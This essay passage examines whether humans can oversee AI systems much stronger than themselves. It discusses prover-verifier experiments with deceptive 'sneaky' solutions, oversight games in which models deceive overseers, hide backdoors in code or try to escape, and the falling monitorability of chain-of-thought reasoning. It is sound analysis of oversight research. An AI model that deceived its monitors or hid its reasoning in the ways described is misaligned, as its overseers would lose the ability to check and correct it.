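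The experiment is evidence against the claim that people can't check a stronger system's conclusions, at least where the developer already knows the right answers and can train on them. But the sneaky solutions became subtler during training, and in a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at spotting their errors. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the large model, but at a ten-thousandth it became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small verifier may be fundamentally unable to do the job, but they hadn't tuned the training for every size and couldn't rule that out as the cause.

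### An overseer 400 points weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how checking gets harder as the capability gap widens. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit an overseer. They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, and compared those ratings with its general ability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points above its first overseer in general ability. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should expect to score about 9% of the available points.

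| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though it makes debate look by far the safest.

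These estimates already allow for help from intermediate overseers. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, but every check has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage against a system of equal general ability, and the system it must check is 500 points stronger. By the paper's formula, the overseer succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediates the total falls to 16%, because adding a third check lowers the total more than making each check easier raises it.

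The figures support the claim that people may be unable to check a much stronger system, particularly one that is trying to deceive them. But the figures come from fitted lines, and all the overseers were AI models. In the actual hidden-code games, even the strongest opponents won barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Engels and colleagues also found that more capable models were better at writing harmful code that worked, but no better at disguising it. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from extra general ability than their opponents did. The results depend heavily on the game, so developers may be able to choose forms of checking that favour the overseer.

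### True, but why?

The sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A few lines of algebra prove this, but a drawing shows why it is true, because each odd number is the number of dots needed to extend a square by one row and one column. Checking the algebra is enough to know that the claim is true, but someone who has seen the drawing can also work out what happens with a cube.

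In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Later programs confirmed the result, but many mathematicians still feel that nobody has explained why four colours suffice.

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. Lean proofs are strong evidence that people can check a machine's conclusions on any question they can state exactly. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. If someone defined "prime number" to include 1, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

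Without Lean, specialists have to check a proof themselves, and they are scarce. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and says that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". A government that wanted to rely on such a result would have to find an expert in exactly the right field, who might need weeks to read it.

The October release is too recent for mathematicians to have worked through it, but they have had longer with earlier results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the result impressed the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and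 theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already inspired further work, though the company has an interest in saying so. Mathematicians who can extend a result have probably understood a good deal of it.

*Ten advances* presented ten results on long-standing open problems in nearly 250 pages. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. According to Scientific American, experts who studied the paper in the days after its release grew frustrated because two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical literature without properly citing them.

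The complaint weakens OpenAI's claims of originality, but it also suggests that people could follow some of what the machine found. A mathematician has to see what an idea does in a proof to recognise it as borrowed, so experts understood important parts of those two results within days. But proofs built from familiar ideas are the easiest to follow, so the episode can't show how people would cope with a proof built from entirely new ones. It also doesn't show whether experts understood the other eight results, some of which they may have checked line by line without grasping why they work.

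### Reading the reasoning itself

A polished proof may leave out how its author found it, but many AI models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, gives people a chance to see how a system reached its conclusion and what it was trying to do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes monitoring the chain of thought as the company's main bet for studying how its models behave in new situations.

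The method depends on not rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes while reasoning, so that it has no direct incentive to leave out bad intentions. OpenAI tries to reward its models only for their results. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from such training.

Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

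- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- They have become better at controlling their own reasoning text.
- They can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down.

According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people and programs can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI says its concerns about evasion rest largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and says Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

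Astra also uses a looped design, in which data can pass through the same part of the network several times, so the model can do more of its work before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. If that happens, people may eventually be unable to read any of a model's reasoning steps.

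This supports the claim that people can't follow a system's reasoning without help. It also makes the system's aims harder to check, because a correct answer may reveal nothing about them. But it is weak evidence that the reasoning is too deep for people. A model can also do a simple multiplication without writing down the steps, even though a child could follow them.

Pachocki calls the problem "not necessarily insurmountable". He suggests finding out which training methods keep the reasoning readable, and combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. The AlphaZero study offers some encouragement, because researchers found teachable ideas inside a network that produces no text, though they needed some of the best players in the world to interpret them.

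His essay also argues more broadly that AI is "grown more than designed", so researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but can't fully describe how the whole system behaves. He adds that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. He speaks from close experience but gives no measurements. He is also describing how hard it is to understand the systems themselves. People could still understand a system's discoveries, just as a patient can follow a doctor's diagnosis without knowing how the doctor's brain works.

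Pachocki thinks AI progress will increasingly depend on how much developers trust their monitoring. If companies stopped training models they couldn't monitor, people's failure to understand AI would slow the acceleration that the first claim predicts. But companies might not stop. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them as a defence against other AI systems. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to the danger of powerful AI.

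### Changing the size of the gap

To find out whether understanding breaks down beyond some gap in ability, researchers would have to vary the gap. They could start by using weaker pupils rather than a stronger machine. For example, they could teach AlphaZero's concepts, including those its AI pupil failed to learn, to chess players at every level. A comparison group at each level would spend the same time on ordinary practice.

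If weaker players needed longer but eventually learned the concepts, the limit would be a practical one. It would be more worrying if extra months of good teaching made no difference below a certain rating. Even that wouldn't prove that no one could understand a superintelligence, since a beginner and a grandmaster have the same kind of brain. But it would be the first direct evidence that teaching can fail between minds that share a language if the gap in ability is large enough.

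Mathematics would allow a similar test with successive AI models. Researchers could choose theorems that each model had proved in Lean, so the results were not in doubt, and let experts study the model's explanations for as long as they liked. The experts would then predict how dropping an assumption or changing a definition affects the result, in cases that another Lean proof had already settled. Some explanations should be plausible but wrong, like the sneaky solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, to test whether experts could tell when they only felt they understood.

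If experts did equally well with each new model, that would be evidence against the claim that people can't learn a stronger machine's conclusions. If their scores kept falling no matter how long they studied, while Lean still confirmed the theorems, people could still check what machines had found but could no longer understand it.
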